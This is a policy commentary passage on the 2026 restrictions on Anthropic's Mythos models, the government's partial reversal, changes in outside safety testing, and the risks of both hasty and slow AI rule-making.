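On June 9, Anthropic launched two models of the same class, with new safeguards against misuse (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, 2026). Three days later, it disabled access to them in response to a US export-control directive (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*, 2026). Within days, a group of cybersecurity experts asked the government to ease the limits (BanklessTimes, *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reports a lawsuit over the restrictions.

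On June 26, the government restored some US companies' access to Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The South China Morning Post (2026), in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, describes these companies as "trusted". The strict version of the rule had lasted two weeks.

A rule that a government relaxes within two weeks was probably not well designed, and it could have done harm in the meantime because defenders lost a tool for finding flaws. But if the danger is real, a short block that turns out to be too broad is a fairly minor mistake, and a government that waited for a perfect rule might never have acted.

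Outside testing did not keep improving after the alarm either. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that in September, five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Fading concern might explain this, but so might the US limits on foreign access. If those limits were the cause, a rule made in alarm led to less testing. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access, so the overall trend is unclear.

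Repeated alarms may also lose their effect. Grace collected messages from people who were ignoring fire alarms in airports, hospitals and their own homes, often because the alarms went off regularly. Governments could similarly start to ignore a company's claims if it describes every new model as a historic advance.

Slower rule-making can also fail. By October 2026, Anthropic had had months to think about legislation, and someone leaked its draft federal bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.
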